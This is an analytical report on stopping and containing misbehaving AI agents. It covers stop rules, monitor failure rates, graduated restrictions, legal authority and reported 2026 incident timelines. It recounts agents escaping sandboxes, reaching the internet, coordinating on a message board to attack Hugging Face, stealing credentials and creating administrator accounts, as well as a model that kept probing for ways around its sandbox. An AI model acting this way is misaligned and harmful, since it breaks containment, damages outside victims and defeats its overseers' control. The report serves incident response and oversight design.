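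The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue. This fits the calculation above, in which even a small remaining chance of misbehaviour justifies a stop when H is very large. But the two periods together allow up to an hour of further activity. OpenAI could reduce this risk by restricting the agent as soon as the system pages staff, and using the 30 minutes to decide whether to go further. A written deadline also doesn't guarantee a quick stop, as OpenAI's delay of two and a half hours the following month showed.

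*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another approach, which OpenAI uses for models that work alone for hours or days. A monitor reviews the whole session, because a series of steps can lead to an unacceptable result even if each step looks harmless. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the session and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

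OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious, then adjusted it to interrupt less often. Pausing preserves the session, so the user loses little more than the time needed to review a false alarm. But the user wants the work finished and may dismiss a genuine warning. For serious alerts, an operator could require approval from someone with no stake in the task.

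Microsoft's approach restricts an agent in stages as its estimated risk rises. The system combines signals from the agent's activity, permissions, network and data, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (2026). Depending on the risk and the customer's policy, it can block writing but still allow reading, narrow the data the agent can reach, restrict its network connections or require a person's approval. At the highest risk levels, it can isolate the agent or stop it. For example, if an expense-processing agent encounters suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated, the system could stop it from approving expenses but let it keep reviewing them.

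This is close to the ladder above, with software choosing the level. Its value depends on how accurately it estimates risk, and Help Net Security reports no error rates. A related feature, Dynamic Permissions, gives an agent only the powers its current task needs and removes them afterwards. It was still in preview in mid-November 2026, according to *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026).

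### When the monitoring fails

All these rules depend on a monitor, and even a working one can miss a lot. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight of them every time, Axios reported. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since patched. Ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to catch than attacks designed for a test. But if a monitor catches half of bad runs, the absence of an alert only lowers the estimated chance that a run is bad from 1% to about 0.5%.

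Without monitoring, misbehaviour can go unnoticed for longer. If a monitor would catch a run of bad payments in five minutes and an accountant would catch it in five hours, losing the monitor makes the potential harm 60 times as large. That increase alone can justify restricting an agent whose behaviour hasn't changed.

The loss may also be a sign of misbehaviour, because an agent or an attacker could have disabled the monitor. Suppose one run in 10,000 is bad, bad runs disable their monitoring 10% of the time, and ordinary faults interrupt monitoring in 0.1% of good runs. The chance that a run with no monitoring is bad is then:

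(0.0001 × 0.1) / (0.0001 × 0.1 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 1%

That is about 100 times the usual rate and well above the supplier-payment company's 0.3% threshold for read-only mode. If monitoring fails for every agent at once, an ordinary outage is the more likely cause, but the operator still can't see what any agent is doing.

The fallback should therefore start automatically. The monitor could send a signal to the tool gateway every ten seconds, and the gateway could put the agent into read-only mode after three missed signals. An agent making 20 calls a minute would make about ten in those 30 seconds. The monitor should send the signal only if it has recently processed a test entry from the agent's log. Otherwise, it could keep sending the signal after the logs have stopped arriving. When monitoring resumes, the monitor should check the records from the gap before the agent leaves read-only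 mode.

With an unreliable monitor, this rule would restrict well-behaved agents every time the monitor failed. A spare monitor would help, but OpenAI estimates that its monitoring already uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. Read-only mode is a good default because it limits both the harm during a real problem and the disruption from an ordinary outage.

### Narrower restrictions and redirection

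Some organisations worry that operators will shut down more than they need to. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) assesses AI systems by how well operators can observe and control them. An operator who can stop a system but can't see which part has failed may have to suspend all of it. The institute recommends designing systems so that operators can isolate the smallest possible part, such as one model or one connection to an outside service, and keep the rest running.

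One hypothetical example from the Japan AI Safety Institute is a planning agent that reads a report containing hidden instructions and orders an unauthorised shipment. In one version, the company can't find the cause and goes back to manual work. In the other, software traces the order to the report, blocks it and lets other operations continue. The example isn't evidence that the approach works, but it shows why operators should keep detailed logs and build separate controls before an incident. An operator who has neither may still be right to stop everything, because the alternative is to guess which parts are safe.

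Check Point, a security company, argues that operators should usually redirect an agent instead of stopping it. According to the Finnish trade publication ETN, Check Point accepts that an agent hijacked by an attacker needs an immediate, automatic stop. But it says agents more often cause trouble by pursuing their task too hard, for example by deleting files that are in the way. Stopping them also stops useful work, and people may look for ways around safeguards that interrupt them too often.

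*OSGuard* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate computers, shows one way to redirect an agent. A separate model compares each proposed action with the user's instruction and the current screen. If the action is unsafe or unrelated to the task, the system blocks it and returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same point.

In Check Point's laboratory tests, offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as simply blocking dangerous actions, ETN reported. Agents offered an alternative also finished their tasks nearly as often as agents with no safeguards. These were research experiments, not product tests, and Check Point sells security software. There is some independent support from *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), which used fixed rules to track how data moved through an agent's tools and sent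 the agent specific feedback when it broke a rule. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attacks succeeded and agents completed more tasks than they did without a defence.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), which describes a system that sends unsafe plans back for revision, acknowledges that its benchmark results may not hold against new attacks and that each revision takes extra time. Redirection can also prevent only the harm that the software recognises. Suppose it would avert half of the $2 million harm in the supplier-payment example and cost $500 when it was not needed. At a 0.9% chance of misbehaviour, its average cost would be about $9,500, slightly more than the $8,555 for read-only mode. If it averted 80% of the harm, as read-only mode does, its average cost would fall to about $4,100, making it the better choice.

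Check Point's distinction between hijacked and overeager agents is also hard to apply early on, when their logs may look the same. An overeager agent can be dangerous too. OpenAI found that earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but its long-running model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. Operators can allow for this by limiting how many times they redirect an agent before restricting it. The shop might suggest an alternative after the first blocked action, switch the agent to read-only mode after the third, and pause it after the tenth.

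## Who may order a stop, and what laws and official guidance say

The person who can impose these restrictions may not have permission to do so. In the shop's refund incident, the engineer on duty spent ten minutes finding someone willing to close the refund service. Six $40 refunds went out each minute during the search, costing the shop $2,400. When a vendor hosts the agent, the shop's manager has the right to stop it but may have no control that does so.

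### Five parties that could stop an agent

| Who | What they can reach | What they know | What they lose if the stop was needless |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-call engineer | The operator's own gateways, credentials and machines | Alerts and logs, but often not what a stop would cost | Standing with colleagues, perhaps a job |
| Business owner, the manager responsible for the service | Whatever staff will do on instruction | Customers, deadlines and costs, but rarely the technical evidence | Income |
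| Model supplier | Inference, for one customer or for all | Patterns across customers, but little about what a tool call did | Fees and customers' trust |
| Cloud provider | The machines, accounts and connections it hosts | Traffic and computing use, but not the agent's task | Fees, and perhaps a claim for breach of contract |
| Government | Companies within its jurisdiction, by legal order | Reports from many companies, usually late | Public support, and services it uses itself |

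The engineer and the business owner each have only part of the information needed to decide on a stop. The engineer can see that refunds don't match orders, while the business owner knows that closing the refund service for two hours costs more in the week after Christmas than in a quiet week in June.

Suppliers can see problems that no single customer can. If agents at 40 companies start deleting files after the same model update, each company sees only one odd incident, but the supplier can spot the pattern and withdraw the model from all of them. A mistaken withdrawal would also affect every customer. If a supplier withdrew a model because one shop had written bad instructions, it would stop thousands of agents that were working properly.

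IT Brew asked whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should stop AI that is part of a company's business software. Both need the power to do so, because they deal with different faults. Their contract should state how the customer can have its own agent stopped at any hour, how fast the vendor must act, and how the vendor will warn customers when it withdraws a model. MeriTalk reported that participants at NIST's May workshop also wanted clear responsibilities across vendors and other partners.

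### Standing authority

An operator can avoid the ten-minute search by giving the on-call engineer standing authority. Under standing authority, a named person may stop an agent without asking anyone, and the operator won't punish a mistaken stop made in good faith.

The protection from punishment is as important as the permission. Suppose an engineer expects a false trip to do 10 units of damage to their career. Failing to stop a misbehaving agent would do only 2, because nobody else noticed the problem either. An engineer who considered only their own interests would stop the agent when:

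2p > 10(1 − p)

This requires p, the probability that the agent is misbehaving, to be above 83%. The company in the supplier-payment example should order a full stop at 2% if the only alternative is letting the agent continue. The numbers for the engineer are invented, but any workplace that blames people more for visible interruptions than for missed warnings will raise the threshold.

Removing the punishment for false trips creates the opposite risk, that engineers will stop agents too readily. The operator can limit this risk by requiring more approval for more disruptive stops. The shop's engineer might be allowed to put any agent into read-only mode, but need a second person's approval to shut down every agent at once. If the second person doesn't answer within five minutes, the engineer could go ahead alone. Staff should still review each false trip, to correct the alert or the rule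 that led to it.

"Good faith" also needs a definition. The shop could require the engineer to record a reason for suspecting harm, stay within the written limits and tell the business owner promptly. Stopping another team's agent to free up computing power would not qualify. The authority has to pass to a named deputy on every shift. It lets one person stop an agent quickly, but it shouldn't include restarting the agent, which still needs the agreement of others.

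### The stop procedure in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, assesses people's credit or helps to run critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. A switch that cuts the power halfway through a task may therefore not meet this requirement.

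Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. If the organisation has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. The decision to stop therefore rests first with that organisation. Regulators can also order companies to correct, withdraw or recall systems that break the rules.

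None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as machinery. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

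### Bills in the US Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several bills on stopping AI systems. They differ most in who would give the order.

| Bill | Main requirement | Who would order a stop | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large providers keep the ability to stop their models | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after a serious incident | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
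| AI Emergency Button Act | Anyone selling an advanced model in the US gives it a kill switch | The company | A senator blocked fast-track passage on 16 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST writes standards for identifying, monitoring and controlling agents | No new power to order a stop | Introduced in the House in September |
| Frontier Act | Developers undergo audits and risk assessments | The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a company's AI development | Introduced in the House in July |

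Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, US House of Representatives, 2026) has the most detailed provisions on stopping a model already in use. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

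The bill also lists milder measures, such as slowing inference, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to a backup. The Secretary of Homeland Security would only have to consider requiring these measures, although Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says companies would have to be able to take some of them.

An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary, acting through CISA and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that a serious incident has occurred.
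2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident.
3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable. It preserves its records and the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and notifies users where it can.
4. The company confirms that it has complied, and CISA checks through an audit, an inspection or other evidence.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

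A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore wait seven days for an answer about a mistaken order. Defying the order would cost up to $20 million a day.

Under the bill, serious incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill might therefore not have applied to the July breach of Hugging Face, which prompted its introduction, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation. This is debatable, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, from Tom's Hardware, also describes the emergency power as applying to deployed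 models.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to order a stop with companies. When Kennedy asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could apply to search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

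The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year to publish standards covering tamper-proof logs and a continuously updated inventory of agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed the bill as awaiting formal introduction on 16 September, and IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reported on 21 September that the sponsors had introduced it.

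WLRN reports that the Frontier Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict development only if a company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could use this power before any harm happened, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have occurred.

### The dispute over a government switch

Supporters want a last resort for when a company can't or won't stop its own model. One said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a model that escapes control. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* compares the bill to keeping a foot ready at the brake. Before the incidents of 2026, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had called for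 emergency plans for when human oversight fails to constrain an AI system.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would send orders to individual companies, which would carry them out on their own systems. The bill doesn't propose a universal switch for AI, which Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew was nearly impossible. He compared it to shutting down the internet globally. But a critic quoted by Computer Weekly noted that criminals could run open or foreign copies that no US order can reach. The bill would therefore do little against deliberate misuse of such copies, but it could still stop a failure in a widely used model that one company hosts.

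Essential services are a harder problem. If the government orders a model offline and a hospital's message-routing agent runs on it, patients could suffer within minutes, even though the hospital may have done nothing wrong. An order must be proportionate, and officials have the option of slowing the model or disabling one capability first, but they can't judge what is proportionate unless they know which services use the model. The hospital would also need a backup built beforehand, which the bill doesn't guarantee.

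People also disagree about whether to trust the government with this power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* stressed that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. The required report to Congress and the right to go to court offer some protection. However, the definition of loss of control sets no minimum harm. It covers any deployed system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, so an official could cite a minor failure to justify an order. The company's first appeal would go to the Secretary who issued the order.

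The government can already restrict access to models by other means. About a month before the Hugging Face breach, the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would add a new power without limiting the existing ones, although an order under a law with defined triggers and an appeal might be easier to challenge than an improvised restriction.

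Computer Weekly's critic also warned that an attacker could steal the switch, hold it for ransom or forge an order. Because companies would carry out orders themselves, their staff could check each one by calling a known number before acting. Companies could also require two people to approve shutting down a whole model. These checks take time, but a government order would be slow anyway because officials would first have to gather evidence and consult. Companies therefore need their own staff and automatic rules to deal with fast harm.

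The duty to keep a working switch is easier to defend than the emergency power, because it costs a large company relatively little and helps whoever gives the order. But while the bill would require companies to "maintain" the ability to stop a model, it doesn't explicitly require them to test it. Unless the detailed rules added tests, companies might not find out whether their switches work until after the first emergency order.

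### Official guidance on shutdown and restart

Government agencies have published voluntary advice. In *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the NSA dates to 30 April 2026, six agencies advise organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. The shop's ten-minute hold on refunds would be one example. In August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to be able to cut agents off from inference. A company that rents its model could do this at a gateway or through its supplier.

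The most detailed advice is the set of ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies arrange them in five stages:

- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitors.
- **Respond:** collect and keep evidence, and shut down undesired activity.
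- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before agents resume.
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

The agencies advise operators to design controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them, according to National Law Review. Operators should limit agents to the systems and outside addresses their tasks need. They should pay special attention to agents copying a model's weights or running inference that nobody monitors, because either could let an agent keep working after the operator had cut off its normal access.

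Operators should also write shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that break down or that someone has tampered with, The Vanguard USA reported. Listing these events separately is useful because they call for different responses. The shop's policy might look like this:

| Event | First response | Who may approve a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds match no order | The on-call engineer suspends the refund tool | The head of payments |
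| The gateway stops enforcing spending limits | The on-call engineer cuts off inference and revokes the agent's credentials | The head of engineering |
| The monitor goes silent | The gateway switches the agent to read-only mode automatically | The on-call engineer, after checking the missing period |
| The monitor's settings have changed without approval | The on-call engineer quarantines the agent | The head of security |

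A laboratory could reasonably be stricter and stop every agent when a monitor fails, because it has fewer customers waiting and its agents may be more dangerous.

Before restarting agents, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, limits on outside connections, shutdown mechanisms and other layers of containment work. The shop could start a harmless test program under the agent's identity and have it try to contact a forbidden address. Staff would check that the gateway blocked the attempt, the log recorded it and the monitor raised an alert. They would then use the kill switch and confirm that the program could no longer get inference. These checks matter after an incident because the agent may have altered a safeguard, or staff may have loosened one while trying to restore the service.

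The agencies also recommend that training, evaluation or deployment start or resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. This fits well with standing authority, because an engineer can stop an agent at 3 a.m. and leaders can decide later that day whether it should run again.

### Outside victims and the accounts agents use

Mitiga's co-founder objected in TechRadar that the October practices neglect the organisations that agents harm. None of the outside parties in the cases disclosed between July and October was training or evaluating an agent when it was affected, so none belonged to the document's main audience. The agencies ask laboratories to notify affected parties, but a notice doesn't include instructions for removing an agent's access. The agencies also ask laboratories to revoke only credentials under the laboratories' own control, so if an agent has created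 an account or obtained a token in another company's system, that company has to find and cancel it.

The article's other main criticism is that the practices list four places to monitor (the model, the harness, the host machine and the network) but omit identity systems, which issue accounts and tokens and record their use. An agent with a valid token can act inside a cloud service without touching any machine the operator watches. The service's own log may then be the best evidence of what the agent did, partly because the agent didn't write it. Mitiga has a commercial interest in such logs, but the omission matters to any company whose agents work mainly through other companies' services.

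Late notices make the problem worse. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system there, according to TechRadar, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. After an 84-day delay, they would have six days to save their earliest records of the breach, and after four months those records would be gone. A victim doesn't need the laboratory's permission to revoke access to its own systems, but without those records it may not know which access to revoke.

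## How long containment took in the incidents of 2026

Several real incidents from 2026 can be timed in the same way as the invented incident at the shop. A full timeline has six points: the first harmful action, the first alert, recognition that an agent is responsible, the decision to stop it, the effective stop, and notice to those affected. Only two of the incidents, both at OpenAI, have enough clock times to measure much of the time to contain.

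### The training run of 20 September

On 20 September, OpenAI was training a research model in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. The agent nevertheless managed to send questions to a public chatbot, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish summary of OpenAI's report on the incident, gives these times:

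- **09:50:** The agent gets its first answer from the chatbot.
- **10:02:** OpenAI's monitoring system raises an alert at the highest priority.
- **10:05:** A human reviewer acknowledges the alert.
- **12:34:** The run ends.

Containment took 2 hours 44 minutes. The monitor took 12 minutes to raise the alert and the reviewer took 3 minutes to acknowledge it. The other 2 hours 29 minutes, or 91% of the total, passed between the acknowledgement and the stop.

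OpenAI said the run "did not stop automatically as expected". This technical failure led to indecision, which OpenAI described as "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", NDTV reported. Staff may have taken the lack of an automatic stop as a sign that the alert was less serious than it looked. TechSpot reported in the headline of *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) that the company's "kill switch failed", but the manual stop seems to have worked once someone used it.

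Either failure alone would have done less damage. The reviewer's uncertainty wouldn't have mattered if the automatic stop had worked, and the fault might have delayed containment by only a few minutes if the reviewer had known to stop the run by hand whenever the automatic stop failed. The reported times don't include when the order to stop was given, so it isn't possible to say exactly how the delay divided between decision time and control time.

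A rule OpenAI had introduced in August required staff to pause the run if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Counting from the alert, that deadline passed at 10:32, but the run continued for another two hours. Following the rule would have cut the time to contain from 164 minutes to about 42. OpenAI later built Control Room to make the stop itself faster.

In August, OpenAI was also working on software to end an evaluation if staff didn't respond to an alert within a short time. That software might not have helped in September, because the reviewer responded within three minutes. A safer design would stop the run unless someone has recorded a decision to let it continue.

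The harm appears to have been small. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that the agent sent at least 20 queries, including "What is the capital of France". Fourteen contained clues from its task of identifying the author of a blog post, and OpenAI could not recall them by stopping the run. OpenAI abandoned training of that model and paused tool-using work on its most capable models. Its monitoring may have been quicker than usual that day. DonanımHaber reports that OpenAI's later review found earlier attempts to get around network restrictions, some of which the monitoring had not properly detected.

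### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff had several chances to intervene earlier:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
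- **27 June:** A monitor raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.
- **5 July:** After heavy agent activity crashed a shared internal service, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
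- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, using a rebuilt version of the service.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again, at 00:06 UTC, and set up a new message board that afternoon.

On 27 June, two weeks before the first theft from Hugging Face, detection worked and responders understood that agents were responsible. The failure was in the decision about how to respond. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, but scanning a network may have looked like normal behaviour in a test of hacking skills. Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out started later, but it could have led staff to examine the message board before launching more agents.

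Responders acted quickly on 5 July, but they addressed the service rather than the agents' behaviour. They closed the weaknesses they knew about, and rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board. The leaders of the response didn't know the board's significance, and nobody had told them what the internal team saw in May. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the evaluations resuming.

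OpenAI assessed these warnings differently in two documents published on the same day. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they should have done so.

### From the first theft to the last copy of the model

On 9 July, agents broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. They obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and ran their first commands there less than 12 hours later. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

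Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI, still unaware that its own agents were involved, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned of its agents' role only about a week after the event (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The alert that finally led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and created an administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning. On 20 July, OpenAI found that credentials in its agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging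 Face, and told the company.

OpenAI first acted to stop the agents 8 days and 13 hours after the first theft at Hugging Face. By then the attack had already wound down. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could not establish why. If the runs had lasted longer, the agents might have done much more damage before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

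It is also unclear when containment was complete. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work using the family of research models mainly responsible. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down another saved version from the same family, which staff had missed. Measured from the alert, containment took under six hours if it ended when responders began stopping runs, but ten days if it ended when the last known copy was shut down. The report doesn't link that last copy to any harm, but an operator can't rule out further harm while an overlooked copy is still running.

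OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight, specifically to catch this kind of behaviour.

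### Why stopping agents one by one would not have been enough

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, according to METR. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack. A responder who needed one minute to stop each attacker would have taken nearly 12 hours to stop all 700. New agents would have joined during that time, as they did when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July.

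Stopping the main coordinator probably wouldn't have stopped the group either. That agent coordinated hundreds of others, but METR estimates that it sent only about 10% of all assignments on the board, even during its active periods. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on to others.

The agents also left behind access keys and code. On 19 July, agents using a different research model found these and used them to regain administrator control of the shared service. Shutting down every agent involved in the original attack would not have prevented this. Responders had to stop the whole evaluation and clean up what the agents had created. In the first hours of 20 July, they disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts.

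### What METR was allowed to investigate

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, more than they could read in full. They relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and METR concentrated on the last week of that period. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans to prevent another incident. METR's report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it doesn't confirm what OpenAI's staff decided after the 19 July alert. OpenAI is the only source for when they received the alert and how quickly they acted.

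OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and used roughly $400,000 of credit. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

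### Late discovery, late notice and one quick stop

In other cases, most of the known delay came before the victims learned of the breach. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The public disclosure came at least three months after the earliest activity. One model had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Stopping the model would not have removed the package from those machines, so their owners needed to be told.

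The Australian case involved a government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Doan reported that OpenAI's models had disrupted the site, and TechRadar reported that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia. A faster kill switch would hardly have shortened that delay, because an operator can't stop or report an intrusion it hasn't discovered.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted much faster than OpenAI had on 19 July, but it was dealing with a far smaller incident. A model from OpenAI had used real outside accounts and services during a test, and AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection, according to OpenAI.

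At least one stop became public only because outsiders investigated. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding site. Its moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by directing others to a backup page. Fortune (2026) reported that the activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the site. The researchers who uncovered the case inferred that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down.

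OpenAI later said it hadn't announced the case because the misbehaviour resembled what it had already described. It also said the industry has no clear standard for reporting such incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

### The timelines side by side

The July clock times are in UTC. For the September run, DonanımHaber gives no time zone.

| Incident | First harmful action | First alert | Recognition | Decision to stop | Effective stop | Notice to those affected |
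|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training run | 20 September, 09:50 | 10:02 | 10:05, if the acknowledgement counts | Unknown | 12:34 | Unknown; public report on 25 September |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 July, 12:03; a related alert on 27 June led to no stop | 20 July | Unknown | Began on 19 July, 17:37; last known copy shut down on 29 July | 20 July |
| AISI evaluation | Unknown | 28 July | 28 July | Unknown | Within about an hour of detection | Unknown |
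| Anthropic evaluations | April or later | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; public disclosure on 30 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 84 days after the breach |
| DseWiki | Mid-May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; apparently after OpenAI noticed | Unknown |

The decision column has the most gaps. Companies tend to record when a monitor raised an alert and when a run ended, because software logs both automatically, but someone has to write down when a person decided to act, and why. Without that record, the operator can't tell afterwards whether the decision or the switch was slow, and the two problems need different fixes.

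Where the published times are detailed enough to compare, human judgement caused serious delays. On 27 June, staff knew what the agents were doing and let the run continue. In September, a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. Detection also failed in the attack on Hugging Face, where the monitors that might have caught it were not running on those evaluations. A faster switch would have helped in September only if someone had used it sooner, and it would not have helped Hugging Face before 19 July.

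### How far the evidence reaches

Six incidents are too few to establish a typical containment time. Most of the dates come from companies describing their own failures, and these companies chose what to publish and may not have found everything. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent AI research group, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it.

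Most of the agents were also research systems with fewer safeguards than commercial products. In OpenAI's later tests on ExploitGym, adding ChatGPT's harness and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. Incidents like the one in July may therefore be much rarer among ordinary business agents. But a company whose agents misbehave less often gets less practice at stopping them, so its staff won't necessarily respond faster.

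The largest gap in the public record is incidents that were contained successfully. An operator that stops an agent in two minutes, before it affects anyone outside, has little reason to publish the incident. If there were nine such cases for every slow one that became public, the typical time to contain would be two minutes, but the published incidents would not show it. Undiscovered incidents would bias the evidence the other way, because they have no stop time.

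## The argument for rehearsing containment before an incident

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's automatic stop failed and staff weren't sure whether to end the run by hand. A drill, or planned exercise of containment, can expose both kinds of problem while no agent is misbehaving. In a tabletop drill, staff talk through what they would do, while in a live drill they operate the real controls.

The argument for holding drills has four premises:

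1. Containment controls develop hidden faults.
2. Many of these faults appear only when someone uses the control.
3. A live incident leaves too little time to find and repair them.
4. The losses that practice avoids are larger, on average, than its cost.

Trading firms and large internet companies have run fast automated systems for much longer than anyone has run AI agents, so their experience is a useful test of the argument.

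### How a working control stops working

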